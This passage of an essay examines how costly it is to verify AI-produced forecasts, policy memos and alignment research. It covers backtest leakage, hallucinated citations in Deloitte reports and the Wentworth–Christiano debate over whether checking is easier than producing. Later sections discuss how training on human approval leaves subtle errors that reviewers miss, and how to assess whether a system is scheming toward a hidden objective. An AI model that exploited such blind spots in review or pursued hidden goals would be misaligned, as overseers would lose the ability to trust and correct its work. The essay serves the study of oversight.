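Neither the summer difference (p = 0.935) nor the change since spring is statistically significant. The spring comparison used only 99 questions, and its 95% interval ran from 4.87 points behind the professionals to 2.37 points ahead, so the two teams may still differ by a few points. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in the spring. Metaculus (2026) projected in February that AI would pass its professionals by mid-2027, and the results so far are consistent with that.

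On 5 September 2026 a bot became the first AI to win a different Metaculus contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup, which hundreds of people and bots entered. Other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winning developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the bot. The human entrants weren't necessarily the world's best, and de Neufville considers such wins more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests. The FutureEval comparison is better evidence about the best humans, and it shows a near-tie. For questions that resolve within a few months, using a leading AI forecaster would save the group a great deal of time, probably with little loss of accuracy.

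### Testing on past questions

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by backtesting, which means asking a system about past events and allowing it only information from before they happened. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* backtests a system on 400 ForecastBench questions and reports a difficulty-adjusted score of 71.0, compared with a superforecaster median of 70.9. A company can repeat such a test after every change to its system, but human forecasters can't retake it because they remember what happened.

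Models can't be relied on to forget later events either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that a model trained on web text may recall the outcome instead of forecasting it, and that telling it to ignore later knowledge fails because it can't reliably tell when it learned something. A developer's stated training cutoff is only a rough guide to what a model knows. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o, whose stated cutoff was October 2023, for the date of President Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping that year. It answered that no meeting was on record. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that it could have guessed, because newspapers had discussed a November visit beforehand.

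Search tools also leak later information. Paleka and colleagues restricted a search to January–September 2024 and got a page, supposedly from January, that highlighted the Nobel Peace Prize announced in October. A search for "wuhan" limited to the years before the COVID-19 pandemic prominently featured the city's virology institute. Even if every page were correctly dated, the ranking would still reflect what became important later.

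Sometimes the question itself gives away the answer. For example, a researcher in 2025 might backtest a model on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have resolved by 2025 if the answer was "no". Paleka and colleagues found similar shortcuts in at least 3.8% of one published set of questions and at least 10% of another. Questions written afterwards from news reports have a related flaw, since newspapers report what happened more often than what didn't. A small 2021 language model with no access to news learned to answer one such set of yes/no questions with over 80% accuracy.

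These faults mostly make a system look better than it is, by an amount that is hard to estimate. FutureSearch found no search terms in a sample from its own tests that showed knowledge of later events. But it acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 may have had an advantage over older models because its more recent training data gave it better knowledge of the news of spring 2026. A backtest is still useful for ruling out a bad forecaster, but a team that wants to rely on a good score should confirm it on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

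### Consistency checks

The group can test part of a forecast immediately by asking the AI for the probabilities of related events. The probability that a company trains such a model by the end of 2028 can't be higher than the probability that one does so by the end of 2030. The probabilities that it happens and that it doesn't must sum to 100%. And if the AI gives a 30% chance that AI systems will be able to do all the research by then, and a 50% chance that some company would let them do it alone if they could, its forecast should be 15%. If its direct answer was 5%, at least one of its numbers is wrong.

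Probabilities that contradict each other contain an error whatever happens later. Suppose a forecaster gives an event 70% and its opposite 50%. Replacing these with 60% and 40% improves the total Brier score from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. A person needs perhaps half an hour to write ten related questions and compare the answers. For a forecast that took 40 hours to produce, the ratio of checking time to production time is about 0.01.

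Checking forecasts for consistency is only a partial test, since a forecaster can be consistent and still wrong. Probabilities of 1% that an event will happen and 99% that it won't fit together as well as 40% and 60% do. The check can still expose careless work. Paleka and colleagues, citing earlier research on such checks, write that models "are not very consistent", and de Neufville observes that newer systems understand that probabilities add up to 100% but still sometimes misapply probability. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* mentions that AI forecasting companies offer cross-checks on connected events, such as oil prices and war in the Middle East. Once developers train systems to pass these checks, passing will be weaker evidence of good judgement.

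### Rare, distant and one-off events

The questions behind these records mostly concern things like elections, prices and company announcements, and they resolve within months. A safety team often asks about events that are unlikely, years away or without precedent.

An average Brier score barely reflects skill at rare events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin flips scores 0.125 overall. A forecaster who has no skill on the rare events but improves the coin-flip score from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.1 overall, and so looks better. A safety team may care more about the rare events, because raising the chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 2% doubles the expected harm. By the formula above, distinguishing a forecaster who correctly says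 1% from one who says 2% would take about 1,500 independent questions.

A separate difficulty is that even the best human forecasters lose accuracy as they look further ahead. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. The Metaculus Cup covers only four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks human judgement still has an edge over periods of years, but AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for anyone to test this rigorously. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, from November 2026, mentions one study of 25-year forecasts, which covers only humans.

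Safety teams also want to know what would happen if a government or company acted differently. About a year before that article, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another occurs. The experts interviewed thought the systems were still worse at these than top superforecasters. A correct conditional forecast can also mislead, because governments may pass strict AI laws after serious accidents. Accidents could then be more frequent where strict laws exist, even if the laws prevent some. To study whether AI can separate cause from association, the institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the result.

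Forecasters' general track record looks least reliable as a guide to AI progress, the subject of the 2028 forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and in summer 2026 they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of unsolved mathematics problems, that year. Some experts see no special problem, because results in AI tend to move together and several years of underestimates could amount to one large miss, which even a good forecaster will sometimes make. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting slightly works badly in a field that changes this fast. A few years of closely related outcomes are too little evidence to decide between these explanations. Either way, the group has few independent observations that bear on its question, and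 hundreds of correct predictions about petrol prices add little.

The hardest forecasts to check are those that nobody making a decision today will be able to score against an outcome. For example, Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a demonstration of Metaculus's Autocast tool that included the question of whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100.

### Waiting a few months

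But work that is hard to check now is often easy to check later. Forecasts resolve, and a strategy that looked persuasive in January has visible consequences by July. An AI developer or a safety team could review old outputs every six months, score those that can now be judged, and use the results to improve the AI and its instructions. If a team records a forecast today with a date and precise wording, it will be easy to check next year.

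For the 2028 forecast, the group can get earlier outcomes to check by also forecasting milestones. Suppose it gives equal weight to a fast view, on which the event has a 40% chance, and a slow view, on which it has a 10% chance, so its own forecast is 25%. It then picks a milestone for June 2027, such as a company announcing that an AI system has designed and run a large training experiment without help. The milestone has a 60% chance on the fast view and a 20% chance on the slow view. If it happens, the fast view becomes three times as likely as the slow one, and the group's forecast rises to about 33%. If it doesn't, the slow view becomes twice as likely as the fast one, and the forecast falls to 20%. For simplicity, these figures leave the 40% and 10% unchanged.

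That is useful information for perhaps an hour of work, but the change is modest. Each additional milestone would add less information, because a single surprise in AI progress would affect most of them. The reply also applies only to work that can eventually be checked against events. An estimate of the chance of a catastrophe within 70 years won't become much easier to check in six months, and a group that has to commit money or publish advice before June 2027 can't use the milestone.

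## What does it cost to check a policy memo?

Whoever checks the minister's memo on incident reporting can't run it to see if it fails, as an engineer can with a program, or wait to learn the answer, as a forecaster can. If the law gives AI developers fifteen days to report and the system works badly, nobody will find out how three days would have worked, so someone has to read the memo and decide whether to trust it.

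Suppose an AI system has written ten pages, with 30 citations and a dozen figures, that compare the two deadlines and recommend fifteen days. The minister's adviser has six things to do:

1. Open each source to see that it exists.
2. Confirm that each source supports its claim. The memo might cite a survey of computer failures at banks as evidence that AI developers need ten days to find the cause of an incident.
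3. Recompute the figures, such as the yearly cost to companies.
4. Test the inferences. Even if developers need ten days to find a cause, they may need only one to report that something has gone wrong.
5. Look for missing options and evidence. The memo might omit the option of a short notice within three days and a full report within fifteen, or the experience of industries that already have short deadlines.
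6. Judge the recommendation, which means weighing earlier warnings against the burden on companies and the extra false alarms.

The table gives illustrative hours for checking the memo and for writing it oneself, both for an adviser who knows the field and for one who is new to it.

| Step | Knows the field | New to the field |
|---|---|---|
| Find and read the evidence | 16 | 40 |
| Decide what to recommend | 4 | 8 |
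| Write the memo | 12 | 12 |
| Production cost (P) | 32 | 60 |
| Open the 30 sources | 1 | 1 |
| Confirm that each supports its claim | 5 | 10 |
| Recompute the figures | 1 | 1 |
| Test the inferences | 2 | 5 |
| Look for missing options and evidence | 3 | 40 |
| Judge the recommendation | 2 | 8 |
| Verification cost (V) | 14 | 65 |
| Verification ratio (V/P) | 0.44 | 1.08 |

Ignoring the time spent briefing the AI, the adviser who knows the field saves time if the AI succeeds more than 44% of the time. The newcomer would do better to write the memo herself, however good the AI is. To notice what the memo leaves out, she has to do the same 40 hours of reading that writing it would require. She saves twelve hours of writing but spends seventeen checking the memo's sources, figures and inferences. Even if her reading saved all ten hours of confirming citations, the ratio of checking time to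 writing time would still be 0.92. If the ministry could have asked the expert to write the memo in 32 hours, the newcomer's check takes twice as long as the expert's writing would have.

If the newcomer skips the search for missing material, V falls to 25 hours and the ratio to 0.42, slightly lower than the expert's. This makes delegation look much better, but she can no longer tell whether the best option is missing from the memo.

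### Citations

Researchers have measured the citation steps more than any other part of the check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two tests of AI systems that search the web and write reports with references. On DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks at PhD level, the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. On DRACO, a set of 100 tasks drawn from people's use of the search company Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tests score different things, so the lower DRACO scores don't show that the systems tested on it are worse.

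At the DRBench rates, a memo with 30 citations would have between two and seven bad ones. Even if 94% of citations were right, only about one memo in six would have no bad citations, assuming errors are independent. So if "success" means that every citation is right, p is very low for a memo of this length. But an adviser can usually repair a bad citation in minutes, and she needs to rewrite part of the memo only when no source supports the claim.

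Opening the links is the least informative step. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) scored reports by 14 language models on whether each link worked, whether the page was relevant, and whether it supported the facts attributed to it. The models consistently gave working links to relevant pages, but every provider's models scored lowest on factual accuracy. When the models searched more deeply, accuracy fell while the other two scores stayed the same. An adviser who only clicks through the references would therefore not notice whether a memo reports its sources accurately.

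A source can also support only part of a claim. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pairing of claim and source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. Suppose 20 of the memo's 30 citations give full support, eight give partial support and two give none. Then 67% of the citations pass if the adviser insists on full support, and 93% pass if she accepts partial support. Partial support can range from a harmless rounding to a finding about banks that the memo applies to AI companies, so she has to read the cited passage to judge how serious the mismatch is.

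The adviser could save time by checking a sample. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) uses samples because checking every sentence would be infeasible. For each of 20 research tasks, it takes up to ten sentences from each AI agent that worked on the report. But a sample can easily miss the errors in a single memo. If two of the 30 citations are bad and she opens five at random, she has a 31% chance of finding at least one.

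### The Deloitte reports

In December 2024 an Australian government department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who miss their obligations. The 237-page report cost A$440,000 (Castanet, *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*), or about US$290,000 (Paoli, *Fortune*, 2025). After the department published the report in July 2025, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors, including references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a judge.

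In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance later released, Deloitte said that staff had used AI tools at the end of the project to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations from a list of sources. The firm had trained these staff to review AI output against source materials, and their review "corrected some errors", but "not all were identified". A further review after the first press enquiry found more. Deloitte then ran an independent review under its chief risk officer and delivered a corrected report on 26 September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records that the department replaced that version too, on 3 February 2026, to make further corrections.

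Checking whether a book exists is about the easiest check in the table, and a large firm with a written procedure failed at it before publication. The letter doesn't give the hours staff spent on it, so they may have done very little checking. The case is evidence that d can be low even for easy checks when nobody measures it.

Rudge caught the first error without any research. One reference credited a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford, with a book on a subject that seemed outside her field, and he says he knew at once that either an AI had invented it or it was "the world's best kept secret". A newcomer would have had to search for the book, and searching for a book that doesn't exist takes longer than finding one that does, because there is no obvious point to stop.

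Some of the errors were harder to spot than an invented title. According to the journalist's original enquiry, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released, Deloitte cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title to support a point about modular design, although the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Someone checking only that Carney had published in that journal would have approved the citation. Rudge considered the misquoted judgment more serious than the false references, because the government was relying on the report to describe its own compliance with the law.

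Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report* also quotes his observation that, in the corrected version, Deloitte had replaced single invented references with five or more real ones. This suggested to him that the original claims had never rested on any particular source. A more innocent explanation is that a firm under scrutiny cites generously. But if he is right, correcting the footnotes fixed the visible error without giving the reader any better reason to believe the claims.

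Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, about 22% of the fee, and maintained that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true, but an outsider can't tell whether it is by checking the footnotes. They would have to check whether Deloitte analysed the welfare system correctly, which would mean repeating much of a six-month project.

A second Deloitte report, on merging three universities in Western Australia, contained errors that were even easier to find. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, relaying *The Guardian*, describes a scenario in which costs of A$514 million and A$145 million were totalled as A$399 million instead of A$659 million. Another total was too high by A$311 million, and the report also contained invented references. Deloitte had disclosed using AI for research, summaries and proofreading, but that doesn't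 establish that AI produced the wrong totals.

*WA seeks Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state asked for its money back. The state later suspended the firm from most state contracts for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. Anyone could have found the wrong totals by adding up the columns, which would have taken minutes. An error of this kind also makes the rest of a report take more work to check, because a checker who finds one wrong sum can no longer trust the others. Stephen Bartos, a professor at the University of Canberra, thought the report might need a full manual review or a complete replacement.

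Doubtful benefits are a bigger reason to question a report on mergers than wrong totals. Times Higher Education's *Revise and resubmit* (2026) notes that while "internet sleuths" were identifying the errors, analyses of past mergers were casting doubt on the benefits. If the benefits aren't real, the merger is a bad idea even if the totals are correct.

### What the memo leaves out

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), a study of the rules for AI in New York's courts, distinguishes two kinds of error in AI-written legal documents. A lawyer can find errors of commission, such as an invented case or a misquoted source, by checking the text against the record. Errors of omission, such as a binding precedent that the AI missed, leave nothing in the text to check, so Williams argues that the only way to find them is to redo the work.

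That is right for a newcomer but too strong for an expert. An adviser who has worked on incident reporting for ten years has already done the reading and can compare the memo with what she remembers. This is why the search for missing material takes her 3 hours in the table and takes the newcomer 40, the largest difference of any step. She will still miss some omissions, because her memory is incomplete and is least reliable where the field has changed recently.

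Omissions can also do the most harm. Suppose that 80% of AI-written memos contain a bad citation and 20% omit an important option. A bad citation that gets past the check wastes 20 hours of the ministry's time on average, because most are never noticed but a few end up in the newspapers. A missed option leads to a worse law and wastes 1,000 hours of companies' and officials' time. Without checking, the expected loss is 16 hours from citations and 200 from omissions. If the expert spends six hours on citations and catches 90% of the bad ones, she prevents about 14 hours of loss. If she spends three hours looking for omissions and catches half, she prevents 100. These figures are invented, but looking for omissions would still prevent more loss over a wide range of assumptions. An adviser who is short of time should still do both checks, but she shouldn't start with the citations just because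 she knows how to check them.

Published error rates don't help much here. Williams points out that studies of legal AI measure how often particular tools fail (p), but not how serious the failures are (L) or how likely a reader is to catch them (d).

### The verification-value paradox

Some lawyers doubt that AI saves time on this kind of work. Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that any efficiency gain from AI in legal practice correspondingly increases the need to verify the output by hand, so the net value is often negligible. He defines net value as the efficiency gain minus the cost of verifying the output for "accuracy, completeness, relevance, etc." (quoted in Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii*). Leaving out briefing and failures, that is P − V, and the paradox amounts to the claim that V/P is usually close to 1 for legal work.

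He expects this because AI models have no reliable connection to the facts and people can't see how a model reached its answer. Lawyers must stand by everything they submit, so they have to verify everything the model gives them. In *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), he cites a study in which even tools built for law firms gave false or inaccurate information between 17% and 33% of the time. He also argues that mistakes do more harm as people trust AI more.

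Above the Law illustrates the argument with research that would take a lawyer ten hours. The AI returns 25 citations, and the lawyer must confirm that each case exists and supports the stated proposition, which could take eight hours or more. Eight hours is about 19 minutes per citation, close to the newcomer's rate in the table. The ratio of checking time to producing time is then 0.8, not counting any search for missing cases, so the AI would have to succeed more than 80% of the time to save the lawyer any time.

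Nobody timed that example, however. Lack of data is the main complaint in *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a reply to Yuvaraj in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw. The reply argues that Yuvaraj offers no time-and-motion study and no evidence that cases found by AI take longer to verify than cases found in other ways. It also argues that a draft of 60% quality saves meaningful time, since editing is faster than writing from scratch. A commenter answers that a lawyer can spend a long time establishing that an invented case doesn't exist, a problem she would not have with a textbook's citations, and that verification involves looking for what the AI omitted as much as checking what it included.

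Both sides are partly right, because they have different tasks in mind. Law Journal Newsletters (2026) accepts the paradox but adds that verification is light for low-stakes tasks and heavy for core legal work. Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis and allows that technology can be useful in some contexts. It is too strong as a general law. In OpenAI's tests, review took about 27% as long as doing the work on average, although the graders weren't certifying every statement to a court. But when someone who doesn't know the field does research that a court or a minister will rely on, the table above leads to much the same conclusion as Yuvaraj's.

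### Compared with a junior's draft

His argument is weakest against Slaw's point that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos, expert reports and even drafts by partners. High stakes are a reason to check a document whoever wrote it, so the relevant cost of delegating to AI is the extra checking it requires.

Suppose the adviser who knows the field would otherwise ask a junior analyst to write the memo. The analyst would need 40 hours to write it, and the adviser would need 10 hours to check it, compared with 14 for the AI's version. When the AI's memo is usable, the adviser spends four more hours checking, but the analyst has 40 hours for other work. If the AI's memo is usable 60% of the time and the analyst writes a new one otherwise, the expected total is 14 + 0.4 × 50 = 34 hours with AI and 50 hours without it. These totals leave out briefing because both the AI and the analyst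 need it.

The best argument for delegating memos is that an experienced reader can quickly tell whether the options are the right ones, would read a draft anyway, and can repair a weak section herself. If she checks the AI's memo no more closely than she would an analyst's, checking it takes no extra work.

It is less clear whether she can do that safely. In CFO Dive's coverage of the Deloitte case, the accounting professor Jack Castonguay says that people must review AI work as if an intern or a new hire had prepared it. Many supervisors are less strict with someone they have worked with for years. The adviser can also ask the analyst which sources she read and why she rejected a three-day deadline. An AI system will answer such questions too, but its answer may not describe how it wrote the memo. And an analyst who has read an article rarely cites it as support for the opposite of what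 it argues, so the adviser can skip checks on a human draft that she needs to make on an AI draft.

Human drafts may not deserve the trust they get, though. Slaw's reply claims that many litigators don't read the cases they rely on, copying citations from templates and from one another. The commenter, who has practiced for more than three decades, says he has never seen this. If an institute's senior staff skim human memos for an hour but spend 14 hours on AI memos, it will conclude that AI memos take more work to check, when it has held the two to different standards. It should have the same people check some of each without knowing which are which, and count the errors they find.

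### When competent reviewers disagree

OpenAI's GDPval data suggest that even good checks can disagree about whether a memo is acceptable, although all of these estimates assume that a good enough check would give one answer. Patwardhan and colleagues had several experts compare the same AI deliverable with a professional's. Each judgement scored 1 if the grader preferred the AI's version, 0 if they preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, and agreement was 1 minus the difference between two graders' scores. Average agreement was 70.8% between two experts and 65.7% between an expert and an automated grader built on GPT-5. The second figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automated grader could not grade reliably.

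Two graders tossing coins would agree half the time, so the experts were only about two fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement, and the automated grader about three tenths. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's, so reviewers may disagree more as AI memos improve. The automated grader also agreed with the experts less often on work from capable OpenAI models, which fits earlier evidence that models tend to favor their own output. Some of the disagreement was about layout and style, which matter less in a memo than in a slide deck, so the experts' 71% agreement rate may not apply to policy work.

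Suppose, though, that each deliverable has a right answer and that every expert finds it independently with the same probability. Ignoring ties, agreement of 70.8% implies that each expert is right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time. To get that extra accuracy, the adviser could have two more experts repeat only the steps that call for judgement, which are testing the inferences, looking for omissions and judging the recommendation. At seven hours each, they would raise V from 14 hours to 28 and the ratio from 0.44 to 0.88. If the three experts tend to make the same mistakes, the ministry pays for the extra hours but the majority is right much less than 92% of the time.

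Some disagreements between reviewers have no right answer. One competent reviewer may favor a three-day reporting deadline because she puts early warning first, while another favors fifteen days because he thinks hasty reports are useless. By asking a third reviewer, the minister learns which view is more common among the people asked, not whether the memo is sound. The success probability then depends on who checks the memo, since a reviewer who favors three days may reject a well-argued memo that recommends fifteen.

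So V for a memo depends on what "checked" means, even for one expert reader and one text. Confirming the sources and the sums takes her 7 hours, for a ratio of 0.22. Becoming satisfied enough to sign the memo takes her 14 hours, and getting a majority of three experts to accept it takes 28. The ministry has to choose one of these standards before it compares V with P. If it chooses afterwards, it will be tempted to pick the one that makes delegation look worthwhile.

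## Can a cheap check be trusted?

Whichever standard the ministry chooses, it assumes that someone can tell whether a memo is good in much less time than it took to write. The rule makes this assumption about every task. Researchers have argued over it mostly in the context of alignment research, where the plan is for AI systems to do much of the work and people to check it. Paul Christiano, who has long worked on how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, thinks checking is easier than producing in enough cases for delegation to work. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks people mostly fail to notice what is wrong with work they didn't do.

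### Finding a flaw and showing there isn't one

Wentworth's post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* begins with NP, which is roughly the class of problems, like sudoku, whose solutions are easy to check. People who think about these problems a lot come to feel that checking is easier than solving. Wentworth objects that these problems are easy to check by definition, so the feeling is a poor guide to other problems.

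His counterexample is a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. Such a program is quick to write, but no procedure can determine for every program whether it will halt. A reader added that multiplying two large primes is quick, but someone who sees only the result has no quick way to confirm that it is the product of two primes.

Christiano accepts the counterexample but doubts that it matters for delegation, because the person who delegates can refuse work she can't follow. If she asks for a program that halts and gets one that might not, she can ask for another that obviously does. He compares this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches takes precise instruments, but she can ask for a taller one. So the checker only has to recognise some good outputs. She rejects some sound work, which lowers the effective p, but V stays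 low and d stays high. Another reader pointed out that websites do something similar. Most sites let users write only in a simple format that makes harm much easier to rule out, rather than trying to work out whether the page code a user submits is harmless.

Wentworth replies that asking again helps only when the work looks doubtful, and an opponent would look for work that seems clear to the checker but isn't. He thinks checking gets hard when a claim has to hold for every possible input, as "this program is secure" does, because an attacker needs only one input that breaks it. In his view, writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. He also thinks reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death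 sentence.

Christiano agrees about arbitrary software. On papers, he answers that if including an error carried a death sentence, nobody would be competent to write them either. More broadly, he claims that delegation needs only a meaningful probability of catching bad work, not a very high one, and that confirming a flaw is easy even when finding it is extremely hard. For example, someone who says that a program has a security hole can prove it by attacking the program. People can therefore leave the search to AI systems and confirm what those systems report.

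Whether a meaningful probability of catching a fault is enough depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. A moderate risk of discovery deters a fraudster, who has something to lose, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. If a check catches half of the faults in the ten-hour task, delegating is worthwhile only when a missed fault does harm equivalent to less than about 70 hours of work. That is true of a lot of ordinary software, but probably not of the code that protects a company's trained models.

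The claim about confirming flaws is right, but it covers only part of the checker's job. One reader objected that a team can keep finding and fixing flaws without having reason to believe that none are left. Another reader suggested that the dispute contains two separate claims, both probably true. The first is that doing something for all inputs is harder than doing it for one, and the second is that spotting a noteworthy example is harder than confirming that it is noteworthy. A confirmed flaw is always a good reason to reject the patch, but a search that finds nothing is a good reason to accept it only if the search had a high probability, d, of finding a flaw if there was one.

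Christiano also asked for examples of flaws that stay hard to recognise after someone has pointed them out. He had looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks quickly once shown them. Wentworth answered that he wouldn't expect people to notice such examples even if they were common. He cited jury trials, in which a lawyer can point out the hole in the other side's case and still fail to convince the jurors. But juries can be unreliable for other reasons, such as a court explaining the criteria badly.

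Christiano's argument is stronger for patches than for memos, because an engineer can run an attack and see whether the patch stops it. Some objections to a memo are easy to confirm, such as that it never mentions a short notice followed by a full report. Others, such as that it gives too little weight to early warning, can remain in dispute even when stated clearly.

### Faults nobody thinks to look for

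In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth thinks that if he picked a random object in his house, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find faults that he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects delegated AI work to go wrong in the same way, because the people delegating it don't know what to pay attention to, or even exactly what they want.

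In his more precise example, he pays a contractor to write part of an app and receives a large piece of code. Tools can prove that code meets a formal specification. But he says that writing the specification would take at least as much work as writing the code, which would make V at least as large as P, and that a security expert would still distrust the assumptions behind the proof.

The argument about household goods is weaker. One reader reported the opposite experience, mostly finding clever design on a closer look at popular products. Wentworth says his claim could be tested, but that researching enough products in depth would take a lot of work, so for now it is one person's impression. Even if he is right about refrigerators, buying a flawed one is far better than building one. Hidden faults in goods are evidence that buyers' checks have a low d, but a low d does limited damage when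 the fault is something like a noisy refrigerator.

Christiano acknowledges that there are plenty of cases where checking isn't easier than producing. Wentworth gives a significant probability to people successfully outsourcing most alignment work to AI, though he doesn't expect it to work in general. Joe Carlsmith takes a middle position in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), arguing that some types of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others and that people should be more optimistic about automating those. If he is right, people need a way to tell which tasks are easier to evaluate. A low ratio isn't enough to show this, because the newcomer could get one just by skipping the search for missing options.

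### Errors that survive review

Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published the most detailed account of how checking can fail, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, in May 2026. They separate tasks that merely lack a written standard from hard-to-check tasks, which people judge badly. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise buses reliably. On hard-to-check tasks, human judgement has systematic flaws, so a second or third reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the first.

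Scientists have made such errors without AI. In the nineteenth century, physicists widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the aether, despite a lack of evidence. They abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. In most fields, later results expose earlier mistakes. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because what exposes a mistake could be a dangerous AI system already in use.

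Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI-written research to be harder to spot than errors in human research. AI systems can make mistakes that no human would, and reviewers aren't used to looking for them. For example, an AI agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. AI systems may also come to rely on arguments that people can't follow. Developers also train AI systems on human approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't.

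The effect of training on approval can be large. Suppose that 20 of every 100 AI-written memos are faulty, ten in obvious ways and ten in subtle ones, and that reviewers catch 90% of the obvious faults and 20% of the subtle ones. They reject 11 memos and miss 9, so d is 55%. The developer then trains the model on the reviewers' verdicts, which eliminates nine of the ten obvious faults and none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now reject only about 3 memos in 100, which looks like great progress, but they still miss about 8, and d has fallen to 26%. If training had turned some of the obvious faults into subtle ones instead of removing them, reviewers could have ended up missing more than before. (The numbers are invented.)

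Even if every piece of research is correct, people can make mistakes when they combine the pieces. Before releasing a new AI system, a developer needs what Bowkis and colleagues call an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the system is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't measure that probability directly, because they can't safely give the system an opportunity to do serious harm and see what happens. They have to combine indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty and experiments on weaker models.

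Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a system isn't scheming but share an assumption. Suppose, for example, that each paper reports a result twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Someone who starts at 50% and treats the papers as independent doubles the odds ten times and arrives at a 0.1% chance of scheming. Now suppose that all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, that the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, a scheming system would pass all ten tests as easily as a safe one. A reviewer who checked each paper separately would find nothing wrong, but the chance of scheming would be about 9%, and a thousand more papers built on the same theory would leave it at about 9%.

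None of this requires an AI system to intend harm. Bowkis and colleagues consider only honest mistakes that training has shaped to look right, not sabotage. They rely mostly on argument and don't estimate how common such errors are. They also acknowledge that many of the errors current systems make are relatively easy to catch.

### Forecasts and memos

Forecasters have the same difficulty combining evidence, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. The research group's forecast for 2028 might draw on five trends in AI progress that all depend on continued growth in spending on computers. If the AI system treats them as independent evidence, its forecast will be overconfident even if each trend is accurate.

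But forecasters eventually learn the outcome. They tend to underestimate AI progress, a systematic error that people know about only because events kept exposing it. For questions that resolve within a few months, a long record therefore protects the group from errors that no reader of the reasoning would notice. The 2028 question won't resolve before the group has to act, so on that question the group is in much the same position as the alignment researchers.

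The minister's memo is somewhere between the two. Its 30 citations might all trace back to two surveys that the same industry association paid for. An adviser who confirmed each citation separately would approve all of them and still think the evidence much stronger than it is. To notice, she would have to ask where the sources got their figures, and the previous section's estimate of her checking time doesn't include that step. But a government can amend a bad reporting deadline after two years, and it can learn from countries that chose a different one, so an undetected error in this memo would be harmful but recoverable. A memo on whether to allow the release of a dangerous system is much closer to the alignment case, since there may be no chance to amend the decision.

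### How checkability changes what AI systems produce

If Wei and Karpathy are right, the cost of checking a task also affects how well AI does it. Ryan Greenblatt described both sides of this in two posts in April 2026. The first, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, is about software engineering tasks that are easy and cheap to verify and need no new ideas. He estimates that AI systems can complete tasks of this kind half the time at about 20 times the length they can manage on METR's test tasks, and he considers a factor of well over 100 plausible. He had previously expected a factor of about four. He estimates that the public models of March 2026 had a 50% success rate on such tasks that would take a person between a month and several years. At 90% reliability, the tasks they can complete are much shorter.

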